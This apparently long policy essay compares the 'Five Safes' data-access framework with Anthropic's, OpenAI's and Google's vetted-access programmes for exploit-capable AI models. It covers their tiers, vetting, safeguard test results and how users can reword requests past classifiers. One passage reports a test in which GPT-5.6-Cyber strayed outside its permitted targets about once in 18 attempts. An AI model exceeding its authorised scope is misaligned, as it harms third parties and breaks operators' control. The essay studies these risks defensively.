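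Differential privacy can't replace the rest of the framework. It typically protects totals and averages, as Culnane and colleagues acknowledge, but the labour economist needs to work with individual records. They are right, though, that the lack of a minimum is dangerous. UK Biobank had measures under all five headings and still let files out unchecked. Some supporters have started to propose minimums. Boniface and colleagues, whom Green and Ritchie cite, suggest "red lines", such as a rule that only fully anonymised data may go to users without restriction.

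The critics' strongest argument is that vetting can't guarantee that people will be safe. Intelligence agencies spend heavily on vetting their staff, and some of those staff still betray them. Motives change, and ordinary curiosity about a neighbour or former partner can be enough to lead someone to misuse data. Whether they give in to it depends a lot on the chance of getting caught. Supporters can correctly reply that "safe people" also covers training and the habit of following procedures, which an agency can improve, but this doesn't answer the point about betrayal. UK Biobank had an even more basic problem, because in two of the three cases the person who exported the data had never been vetted.

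Culnane and colleagues conclude from this that the framework is less like a graphic equaliser than a house of cards. An untrustworthy user may lie about the project, get around the setting's security and include stolen records in the outputs. Green and Ritchie also hold that the dimensions depend on each other, so the question is whether a failure in one must cause the others to fail.

If UK Biobank had checked the files leaving its platform, a person with a borrowed login would have found it much harder to export half a million records. The Committee is too confident when it says that with a check in place this kind of incident "should no longer be possible", because a user can still photograph or record the screen, as the critics point out. They add that doing so would be slow and risky for the thief, and that remote access at least prevents the loss of the whole file. Their warning about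 remote access is sound, but agencies already act on it to some extent. ONS, for example, keeps its level 1 datasets in secure rooms.

Culnane and colleagues' objection to project approval is weaker. They argue that applicants describe their own projects, so a dishonest one will describe a good project, and they ask why a trustworthy person would ever propose a bad one. But honest applicants can easily propose bad projects, like the retailer that wanted earnings records for private profit. Project approval is useful for judging what people admit they want to do. It does little against people who lie, and all three UK Biobank listings involved approved projects.

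A stronger criticism is that an agency may judge a dataset only once, when it releases it, while other information that could help someone re-identify the people in it keeps appearing. The Australian Computer Society proposed adding a "safe lifecycle" for this reason, and Green and Ritchie say that the existing five can cover it. They can if someone repeats the assessment, as the British scheme partly does by making accreditations and projects expire. Reassessment is much more useful when the agency still holds the data. UK Biobank can tighten the rules on its platform in response to new AI models, but it can't remove detail from a file that somebody downloaded in 2015.

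Lastly, Culnane and colleagues say that the framework can weaken privacy law by replacing legal rights with vague tests, which benefits governments that want to share data. This worry was fair in South Australia, which had written the Five Safes into a data-sharing law but had no privacy law for its public sector. It applies less in Britain, where a project must comply with the law before it can be accredited. Green and Ritchie treat legality as part of "safe projects" and reject a proposal to make it a sixth "safe".

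On the whole, the critics show that an organisation can use the Five Safes and still protect its data badly, which Green and Ritchie admit, but not that a well-run facility with all five controls is unsafe. The critics are more convincing than the supporters on deliberate misuse, which the supporters have written least about.

### Sending the code to the data

OpenSAFELY, a University of Oxford platform for studying the GP records of most people in England, requires less trust in researchers than an ordinary secure platform, where they log in and work with the records directly. Its founders built it in 2020 for research on Covid-19. OpenSAFELY's users write their analysis on their own computers and test it on made-up data with the same structure as the real records. They then submit the code, and the platform runs it inside the data centres where GP software suppliers already keep the records.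 Trained staff check the resulting tables and charts before the researchers receive them, and the researchers never browse individual patients' records.

Researchers have to publish their code, and a public website logs every analysis they run, so anyone can see who ran what and for which approved project. This openness follows the critics' reasoning about temptation, since people are less likely to look up a neighbour when they expect to be caught.

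The design would have made the UK Biobank exports harder, because someone with a borrowed login could not have opened a table of patients, changed it slightly and exported it. They could still have submitted code that tried to hide patients' details in an innocent-looking table, so the platform depends on its output checkers and on people reading the logs. Researchers also can't look through real records for odd entries that the made-up data don't contain. The design works best when researchers can specify their questions in advance.

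### What the record shows about deliberate attackers

These cases suggest that someone who means harm can still use an approved person's account, or do something other than their approved project. Keeping the sensitive material in one place makes it possible to cut off access quickly, but it doesn't prevent theft if users can take out unchecked files.

The record of known thefts doesn't show how often attempts succeed, because nobody knows how many people have tried to misuse a secure research environment. A facility with no known thefts may have strong defences or may never have faced a serious thief. Most researchers have little to gain from stealing data. A labour economist could not easily sell pension records, and she would lose her career if she tried. A criminal who gained access to an AI model that can develop exploits could use it to make money straight away, so more people would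 have a reason to lie to pass the checks.

Misuse of AI security tools would also be harder to detect. UK Biobank learned of the exports because the sellers advertised them publicly and a researcher spoke up. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network doesn't need to advertise. The platform closed nine days after the email. As far as anyone knows, that delay did the volunteers no further harm, but an attacker with a working exploit could seriously damage the hospital in one night.

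## What do AI companies offer verified security workers?

AI companies try to limit that kind of damage by giving each user only the model capabilities their work seems to need. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do this through trusted-access programmes.

### Anthropic's three tiers

For six months Anthropic ran two schemes side by side. One, Project Glasswing, gave a small group of organisations its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. It launched in April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in sectors such as healthcare and energy, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands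 Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026).

The other scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program, let ordinary security teams work with fewer blocks, but only on the Claude Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable at security work than Mythos. By August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the public could also use Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, with dual-use security work blocked. A bank outside Glasswing could therefore get looser safeguards only on the weaker models.

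On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes. Every approved user can now get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the three tiers differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Much of the work they cover is penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, or red teaming, in which testers imitate a real attacker. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, sets out these terms:

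| Tier | Work permitted | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

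A hospital's security team with Defense Access, for example, can ask Claude to take apart a malicious program found on a ward computer. If the team wants to attack its own network to see how far an intruder would get, it needs Red Team Access, for which Anthropic asks for much more evidence. If the hospital hires a testing firm for this, the firm has to apply, and it needs a second approval because an ordinary grant covers only work on the user's own systems.

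Anthropic's top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test things like flight operating systems, power grids and the networks banks use to pay each other. A power company doesn't qualify just by running a grid, and Anthropic expects most such companies to need only Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

Everyone is barred from some work, such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. Even in Red Team Access, Anthropic blocks attempts to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security.

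Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for the models they already used. This is convenient but fits the tier's description poorly. A software company that joined in April to scan its own code now has access meant for people who test power grids, even if it does no such work.

Anthropic's offer has changed little since October. The company has added a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and will tighten the login rules for Defense Access from 15 December.

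### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier and aimed at a wider public. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme opened in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations. In April it set out to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model with extra training for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes both steps. This version refused fewer legitimate requests and could examine compiled software without the source code. The Hacker News (2026) dates its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to June.

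OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers that the company set up in August under the name Daybreak. The difference between them involves the two places where a request to an OpenAI model can fail. Separate safeguards around the model screen requests about security, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them.

- Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's own refusals remain. OpenAI recommends this tier to most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and testing patches.
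- Daybreak Red provides different models, trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. The first new one was GPT-5.6-Cyber. This tier is for vulnerability research, exploit development and red teaming.

The August announcement opened both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations, which makes Red easier to enter than Anthropic's Red Team Access, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026) describes Red as giving access to "approved organizations", so OpenAI may have narrowed the rule or just worded the description loosely. By then it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. It also promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, mainly for defenders with little money, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks.

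On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it says it trained to stay within the scope that researchers set (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*). A limited number of Daybreak Red customers get it first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Public bodies also have access to OpenAI's cyber models, including NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland (OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*).

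The names of these offerings are easy to mix up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has a product called Daybreak Red Team, whose AI agents test web applications for a customer. This product is separate from OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier, and neither is related to Anthropic's Red Team Access.

### Google's Fairwind Program

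Google started later and has focused more on large organisations. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot of a small security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners. On 2 September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program, which offers a newer version of the model. Its first members are government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. More than 650 partners were taking part at launch, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

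According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, members may give access only to their own security, incident response or penetration testing teams, and may not share or resell it. Google also looks into each applicant's security history and ethical record. An independent researcher seems to have no way to get access.

Google has since used Fairwind to release its larger models. It released Gemini 4 Argon first to selected defenders at the start of October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Four weeks later, it did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

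### Capability as the counterpart of safe data

Tiers in a trusted-access programme play the same role as "safe data" in the Five Safes. An agency leaves more detail in the records it gives to users it has verified. Similarly, a model provider gives unverified users a model that won't write exploits, a verified hospital team one that will confirm a flaw, and a verified penetration tester one that will exploit it. The companies don't mention the Five Safes when they describe their tiers, so this comparison is an outside interpretation.

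Ritchie's advice to leave the data controls until last also works for models. Anthropic largely follows it. Applicants first prove who they are and what work they do, and Anthropic uses that information to decide which safeguards to relax.

A provider can also give customers a model's results without giving them access to the model. In its August announcement, Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt a model directly and try to steer it. Customers using its Claude Security tool instead point Mythos 5 at code they own and get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit. This is like publishing a table instead of the records behind it. Firms that sell security services can likewise apply to give clients finished reports, or a defensive product that clients can't steer, but Anthropic doesn't yet take applications for products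 that let clients prompt the model.

Blocking a model's abilities works differently from removing detail from a file, though. When an agency changes the Brussels man's age to "85 or over", nobody can recover his exact age without information from elsewhere. A safeguard classifier leaves the model's abilities intact, so a user who finds wording that the classifier misses can still get the model to write the exploit. Training a model to refuse changes the model itself, but users can sometimes get around that too.

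The provider keeps control after the release, as UK Biobank does on its platform. Anthropic or OpenAI can tighten a filter for every user at any time, because the model runs on computers that the company or its cloud partners operate.

### How much each tier releases

Agencies can measure the detail in a file numerically, for example with k in k-anonymity. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a test of what it will do for users in each access tier. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published such a test of their own models.

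Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each challenge in each of three conditions, which makes 50 trials per condition. Help Net Security reports these results:

| Access | Trials that the safeguards blocked | Trials that the model completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
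| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

With Red Team Access, the model succeeded 68% of the time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate with no safeguards at all, so the remaining safeguards don't hinder these users on tasks of this kind and wouldn't hinder an impostor either. Once someone has Red Team Access, protection against this sort of attack depends on whether Anthropic approved the right people and notices what they do.

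A high number of blocks is a good result for Defense Access, because the tasks are attacks and this tier isn't meant for attacking. But the test doesn't measure how often the safeguards block defenders from doing permitted work. Anthropic warns approved users on its help page to expect some of these blocks, but doesn't say how often.

Four successes in 50 trials is a rate of 8%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Even that range may be too narrow, because it treats the trials as independent, and all four successes could have come from one easy challenge. If the rate is 8% and every attempt has the same chance, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. They would also have set off the filters many times, so the safeguard works much better if someone at Anthropic looks at repeated blocks and withdraws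 access.

OpenAI used a different measure, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which is the share of requests for advanced offensive help that a model responds to. Examples include requests to chain several exploits, bypass a login, or give an ordinary account administrator privileges.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
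| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

"Completed" is slightly misleading here. OpenAI says the test measures how often the model will answer, and an answer may contain an exploit that doesn't work. The 95.0% therefore isn't comparable to Anthropic's 68%, which counts finished operations.

One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while the other three versions refused. A red team might want such a program to show a client what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, but a thief could make the same request to get into other people's accounts.

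The rise from 1.5% to 2.0% is probably small because OpenAI chose requests that Daybreak Blue isn't meant to serve. Removing the outer safeguards makes almost no difference to these requests because the model refuses them anyway. Blue could help a lot with everyday defensive work, where the outer filter is more often the obstacle, but this test doesn't measure that.

Blue users still have a model that could do harm. OpenAI ran another test, ExploitBench, in which an AI agent has to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. In the standard version, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue did best, ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also wrote better vulnerability reports. (Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, says that the Cyber model won every test, but OpenAI's own post contradicts this.) So in August, Blue and Red differed mostly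 in how often they refused requests. The Blue model evidently wrote serious exploits in a test, yet it declined 98% of the requests in OpenAI's set. How someone sets up the task probably makes a large difference, and if so, the 2.0% figure exaggerates how much Blue holds back.

With GPT-6 Cyber, Red customers may now get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. The Vanguard USA quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Cyber beats the company's general flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

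Both companies chose the tasks and ran the tests for products they sell, and outsiders can't yet check the results. The large differences, such as 0 against 34 trials or 2% against 95%, are unlikely to be due to chance, so the tests show that the tiers differ in substance. They are much weaker evidence about whether a determined person with Defense Access or Daybreak Blue could get more than the tier allows, because the published results don't cover attempts to disguise a request.

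### What verified users have found

The case for giving anyone this access is that defenders use it to find and fix flaws. By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. In October, Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, and that it had found another 5,500 itself in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical.

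The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered. ETV Bharat says it is based on 33 reports, while Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* says 33 organisations. The partners also classified their findings differently, so one company's "critical" may be another's "medium".

Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times as large, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, roughly six times the number of reports. Multiplying by five would be reasonable if the members that didn't reply had found nearly as much as those that did. They may well have found less, because companies with impressive results have more reason to answer a survey, and many of the 200 joined only in June.

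Even with these doubts, the numbers are large enough to show that vetted users have used the model for real defensive work. Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Punto Informatico counts just over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws found. The true share fixed is probably higher, because one patch can close several flaws and some fixes may not be counted, but the backlog is clearly large. An attacker who independently finds an unpatched flaw, perhaps with a model from another source, can still exploit it.

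Some evidence about quality comes from outside the companies. In November, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the team that protects the EU institutions' networks reported on a review of 27 software projects that used several companies' models. OpenAI, which supplied some of the models, says the projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. That is a good rate, which matters because false alarms waste the time of the volunteers who maintain much open-source code.

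### Other sources of the same capability

The comparison with safe data fails most seriously because AI providers, unlike statistical agencies, have competitors. A security worker or a criminal who fails Anthropic's checks can try OpenAI. Anthropic excludes individuals from Red Team Access, while OpenAI's August rules let them apply for Daybreak Red. When several companies offer the same ability, the company with the loosest rules determines who can get it.

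Rivals have also caught up faster than Anthropic expected. In April, it thought another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with Mythos's cyber skills. Within a month, Axios questioned that estimate because of GPT-5.5 (*OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026).

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, support the doubt. The Institute tests whether models can attack simulated company networks from start to finish. CyberScoop reports that on a network requiring 32 steps, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos also became the first model to solve a second network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The results show that two rival firms had models fairly close in ability in the same spring. Because the networks were small and had no defenders, the tests don't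 show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

By September, Google could claim that a model from its lightweight Flash line scored higher than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* gives the model's score as 86.2%.

All three companies at least check who gets the versions with fewer blocks. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's files, so anyone can download them without a check, run them on their own machines and remove the training that makes the model refuse. Nobody can cut off these users or see what they ask. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

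If that lag has held, downloadable models reached the level of the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November. This estimate is rough, because the lag surely differs from task to task, and a model that matches another on a test may still be harder to use in a real attack. But it suggests that by December 2026 a provider protects hospitals very little by withholding capabilities its best model had in April. Restricting access to its newest model's capabilities can still protect them until downloadable models catch up.

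Both providers seem to see restricted access as a way to give defenders a temporary lead. Anthropic says that Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before others had similar models, and OpenAI describes a "defender's window" that is closing. A statistical agency promises to keep data confidential for much longer, because a diagnosis that leaks in ten years can still hurt the patient.

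Over time, a statistical agency has to tighten its rules as old files become easier to re-identify. An AI provider should instead loosen an old restriction on a closed model as better open-weight models appear, because the restriction then protects fewer people but still obstructs defenders. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a TechCrunch report. Their case is strong where an open-weight model can do the task that Blue refuses. But attackers don't yet have that advantage on tasks that only the newest closed models can do, and loosening Blue could give it to them.

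## Can an institution vouch for the people who use an exploit-capable model?

However a provider designs its access tiers, it has to decide who belongs in each one, usually without having met the applicants. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore rely on the applicants' employers, who know them, to choose suitable people and answer for them.

### What a sponsor adds to an identity check

Suppose a penetration tester at a security firm wants a model to help her write exploits. An identity check can compare her face with her passport. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company uses the result only to confirm who someone is. This could help the police identify her if she attacked someone, and make it harder for banned users to return. But a passport doesn't show whether she works in security, whether she is careful, or whether she sells exploits outside her job.

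Her employer, the sponsoring institution, knows more about her. Her manager has read her reports and would probably remember if she had attacked a server the client told her to leave alone. Managers know much less about a contractor who joined last week, and even a good manager finds competence easier to judge than honesty.

The employer also has authority over her. A provider can close her account, but the firm can take back her laptop, suspend her or dismiss her. This only helps if somebody at the firm is paying attention. At two of the hospitals in the UK Biobank case, people who weren't registered on a project got access through a registered colleague's account. An employer with such weak oversight can be a poor sponsor even if its written policy is excellent.

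A sponsor should also have something to lose. If a security firm could lose its access over one employee's misuse, it has a reason to choose its testers carefully, even where the provider can't see what they do. The incentive weakens when the firm earns money from access. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) names sixteen companies, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and NCC Group, that can use OpenAI's models on their clients' systems. The clients never get the models, and the safeguards vary by contract. Firms of this size would lose far more from a scandal than they could earn from one dubious client. A small company that depends on this work is more of a worry, because it loses income whenever it turns a client away and its owners can start another company if they get caught. Even approval has some commercial value. *ArmorCode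 gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported one security vendor's acceptance by Anthropic as business news.

Finally, a sponsor gives the provider someone to call. If a model starts attacking a bank's login page, the tester's employer can find out whether the bank agreed to it. But an insider who manages the firm's account could give an accomplice access and then assure the provider that nothing is wrong. Requiring a second person makes this harder. OpenAI tells organisations in *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* to name one person to run their first task and another to review it, and Anthropic wants a named company officer to sign off any service that a firm offers to clients.

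An honest, well-run employer can still be a bad sponsor if someone more powerful can give it orders. In October Anthropic listed reasons it might refuse an organisation, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

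### The evidence Anthropic asks for

To get Defense Access, an organisation must verify its business registration, describe its security work and formally state that it has some basic login protections. Red Team Access also requires company accounts, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access, the top tier, adds centralised login and malware protection on managed devices. Applicants for it must also show that they have authority to test critical systems, and must list the tasks they can't do with Red Team Access.

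Anthropic wants further proof from Red Team applicants, depending on what they are. Some of it involves CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A CVE credit names whoever reported the flaw. Anthropic sets out these requirements:

| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance; one proof of skill |
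| Government red team | The same, without proof of a security programme |
| Testing firm | Any one of: a recent CVE credit, the right to issue CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident response teams), or an accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of these | Registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certifications, and a recent contract, test report or client reference |

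A team can show that it has a "security programme" with an ISO 27001 certificate, a similar audit, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. It can show skill with certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic warns that meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

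Most of this evidence shows that an organisation is real and that its staff are competent. This keeps out casual impostors, but a skilled criminal can also pass a hacking exam. The CVE credit is the weakest item, because one recent credit in a firm's name can satisfy the whole evidence requirement. A credit used to be a fairly good sign of skill, but free AI models have already helped a novice reporter find a critical flaw, and a front company could try to build a record the same way.

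The background checks come closest to testing honesty, but Anthropic relies on the employer's word that it has done them, and its help page doesn't say what the checks should cover. By contrast, the US Census Bureau's researchers go through a background check before they receive their special status. Relying on employers is cheaper and probably necessary, since Anthropic hopes to review Red Team applications within two weeks. But it lets a dishonest employer approve a dishonest employee without Anthropic learning much about either.

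### Why limit the number of users?

The caps of 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access include the administrators of the Claude Console account that an organisation uses to run models through the API. If the organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number of users is back within the limit. It can add people without a new application, but only from the team it named when it applied.

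The limits make it more likely that the person vouching for the team knows everyone on it. They also reduce the chance that a large team includes somebody dangerous. Suppose that one user in 1,000 would misuse the access, independently of the others. A team of 75 would then have about a 7% chance of including at least one such person, and a team of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance. A limit doesn't reduce the damage that this one person could cause.

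Defense Access has no default limit on who in an approved organisation can use it. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers everyone in the organisation, and an administrator can't restrict it to the security staff. A company's receptionist could therefore use the model with the same reduced safeguards as its malware analyst. She is unlikely to misuse this access, but someone who steals her password might, and the company gains nothing from her having it.

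### What an organisation promises OpenAI

OpenAI publishes less detail about the proof it requires from applicants. Persona, an identity-verification company, first checks that the business exists. OpenAI then considers the applicant's intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Once OpenAI approves an organisation, the organisation's administrators switch on access for approved staff.

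OpenAI does spell out what an organisation takes on by joining. Under the participant terms that OpenAI used in early August 2026, the organisation:

- guarantees that its application is accurate and must report any material change
- may give access only to its own staff who have a valid need for it, and may not share or sell it
- is responsible for everything that anyone does with its approved credentials
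- must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse
- must indemnify OpenAI, which means covering what OpenAI has to pay a third party because somebody used the credentials in breach of the terms.

The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply to these terms, though government bodies that can't legally agree to an indemnity are exempt from it. OpenAI reorganised the programme later in August and may have changed the wording.

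Holding an employer responsible for all use of the credentials is a strong rule. The employer can't excuse itself by saying that an unapproved colleague borrowed a login, so it has a good reason to prevent borrowing. The duty to report misuse is harder to enforce, because an employer that reports it may have to admit that it broke the terms and risk losing its own access. Staying silent is another breach, but OpenAI may never find out. The reporting duty works best if employers expect OpenAI to treat an early report more leniently than a cover-up.

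The indemnity protects OpenAI and doesn't directly protect the hospital that was attacked. It pays nothing unless the hospital's claim against OpenAI succeeds, although the hospital might still sue the organisation itself. The indemnity is also worth only as much as the organisation can pay. A large bank could cover serious damage to another company's network, but a five-person testing firm would probably go bankrupt. Unlimited liability is therefore a strong incentive only for sponsors that are rich or have to carry insurance.

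### Training and the personal promise

The British statistical scheme requires each researcher to take a course, pass a test and personally accept a declaration. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published requirements don't include a compulsory course or test, and they don't require every member of an approved team to accept a similar declaration. OpenAI does require users to agree to a policy against cyber abuse, but agreeing to it doesn't show that they understand it.

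Offensive-security certifications can't fill this gap, because they mainly test whether someone can break in. A tester also needs to know where to stop. She could attack a stranger's computer by mistyping a digit in a network address, or publish a working exploit before the software maker has fixed the flaw. Agencies train researchers largely to prevent honest mistakes, and there is just as much reason to train security testers this way.

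AI models add a new kind of mistake, misalignment, which here means a model doing something its user didn't intend. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* quotes OpenAI's warning that reduced safeguards carry risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber kept to its permitted targets 94.49% of the time and GPT-6 Cyber 99.93%. The older model, which every Daybreak Red organisation can use, therefore strayed about once in every 18 attempts. OpenAI ran the test without the safety instructions it adds in real use, so the true rate may be lower. An honest tester still needs to know how to set limits for such a model and how to stop it quickly.

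A short course and test could cover the limits of a client's permission, supervision of AI agents, secure storage of exploits and when to report an accident. They wouldn't stop a criminal, who could learn the answers and lie. A signed declaration would do a little more against deliberate misuse, because the tester couldn't later claim she didn't know the rules or that only her employer had agreed to them. Neither measure would cost much compared with the checks providers already run.

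### How many attackers would get through?

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Neither company's published rules give an error rate, so the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose 10,000 people apply, and 10 of them are malicious. The vetting catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones.

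| Applicants | Number | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9.5 on average | 0.5 on average |
| Honest | 9,990 | About 500 | About 9,490 |

Even this very good system would turn away about 500 legitimate users, who would make up 98% of everyone it refused. It would admit an average of 0.5 attackers per round. If each attacker's result is independent, the chance that at least one gets in during a given round is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

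Compared with admitting everyone, the vetting keeps out an average of 9.5 attackers and wrongly refuses roughly 53 legitimate users for each one. That is easy to justify if an attacker could shut down a hospital. If the provider tightened its checks until they caught 99% of attackers but refused 20% of honest applicants, it would keep out an average of only 0.4 more attackers. It would also turn away about 1,500 more legitimate users, or some 3,700 for each extra attacker stopped. Depending on the damage an attacker could do, the original vetting could be clearly worthwhile even though tightening it would be a mistake.

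Real attackers would also try again. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, which is fair to honest people who forgot a document. But if an attacker had an independent 5% chance each time, they would have slightly better than even odds of getting in within 14 attempts, or about three months. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing new applications with old ones, so that they recognize an applicant who reapplies under a slightly different company name.

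The attackers who pass are also unlikely to be a random 5%. Vetting will catch a careless criminal with a fake company much more easily than a government agency that can set up a real one, with certified staff and several years of accounts. The 0.5 attackers who pass in the example could therefore be more dangerous than most of the 9.5 the provider refused.

### The cost of one mistake

In a secure research environment, a dishonest researcher can usually take only the records in her project, and only if she gets them past the output check. An attacker with an exploit for widely used software can target anyone who hasn't installed a fix, and can sell copies to other criminals. Closing his account stops him from making more exploits with the model, but it doesn't take away the ones he has.

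OpenAI's own use of GPT-6 Cyber suggests how much one account might produce. Business Today reports that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA relays a CyberScoop version that also mentions exploits and a TechCrunch version that describes patches for 948 "potential issues". TechCrunch puts the cost of the bug hunt at $1.2 million, which is less than $1,300 each if it covers all 948. An ordinary customer without OpenAI's expert staff and computers would probably pay more and might attract attention long before reaching 948, although an attacker may need only one exploit.

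A data breach can still be worse than a stolen exploit, because nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again, while an exploit stops working on every machine that installs the software maker's fix. The extra damage from a wrongful admission also depends on whether the attacker could have got the same exploit from a downloadable model. One wrongful admission is likely to do more harm than one at a data centre when the model is well ahead of downloadable ones and the targeted software is common and slow to receive fixes.

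Refusing a legitimate user can also do harm. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that staff responding to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, couldn't use the most advanced models. A company with an intruder in its network needs help that day, whereas an economist can usually wait a month for data.

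Tiers reduce the harm from slow or mistaken decisions. An organisation that applies for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. Anthropic can therefore be stricter about Red Team Access than it could if it offered only one level.

### People without an employer

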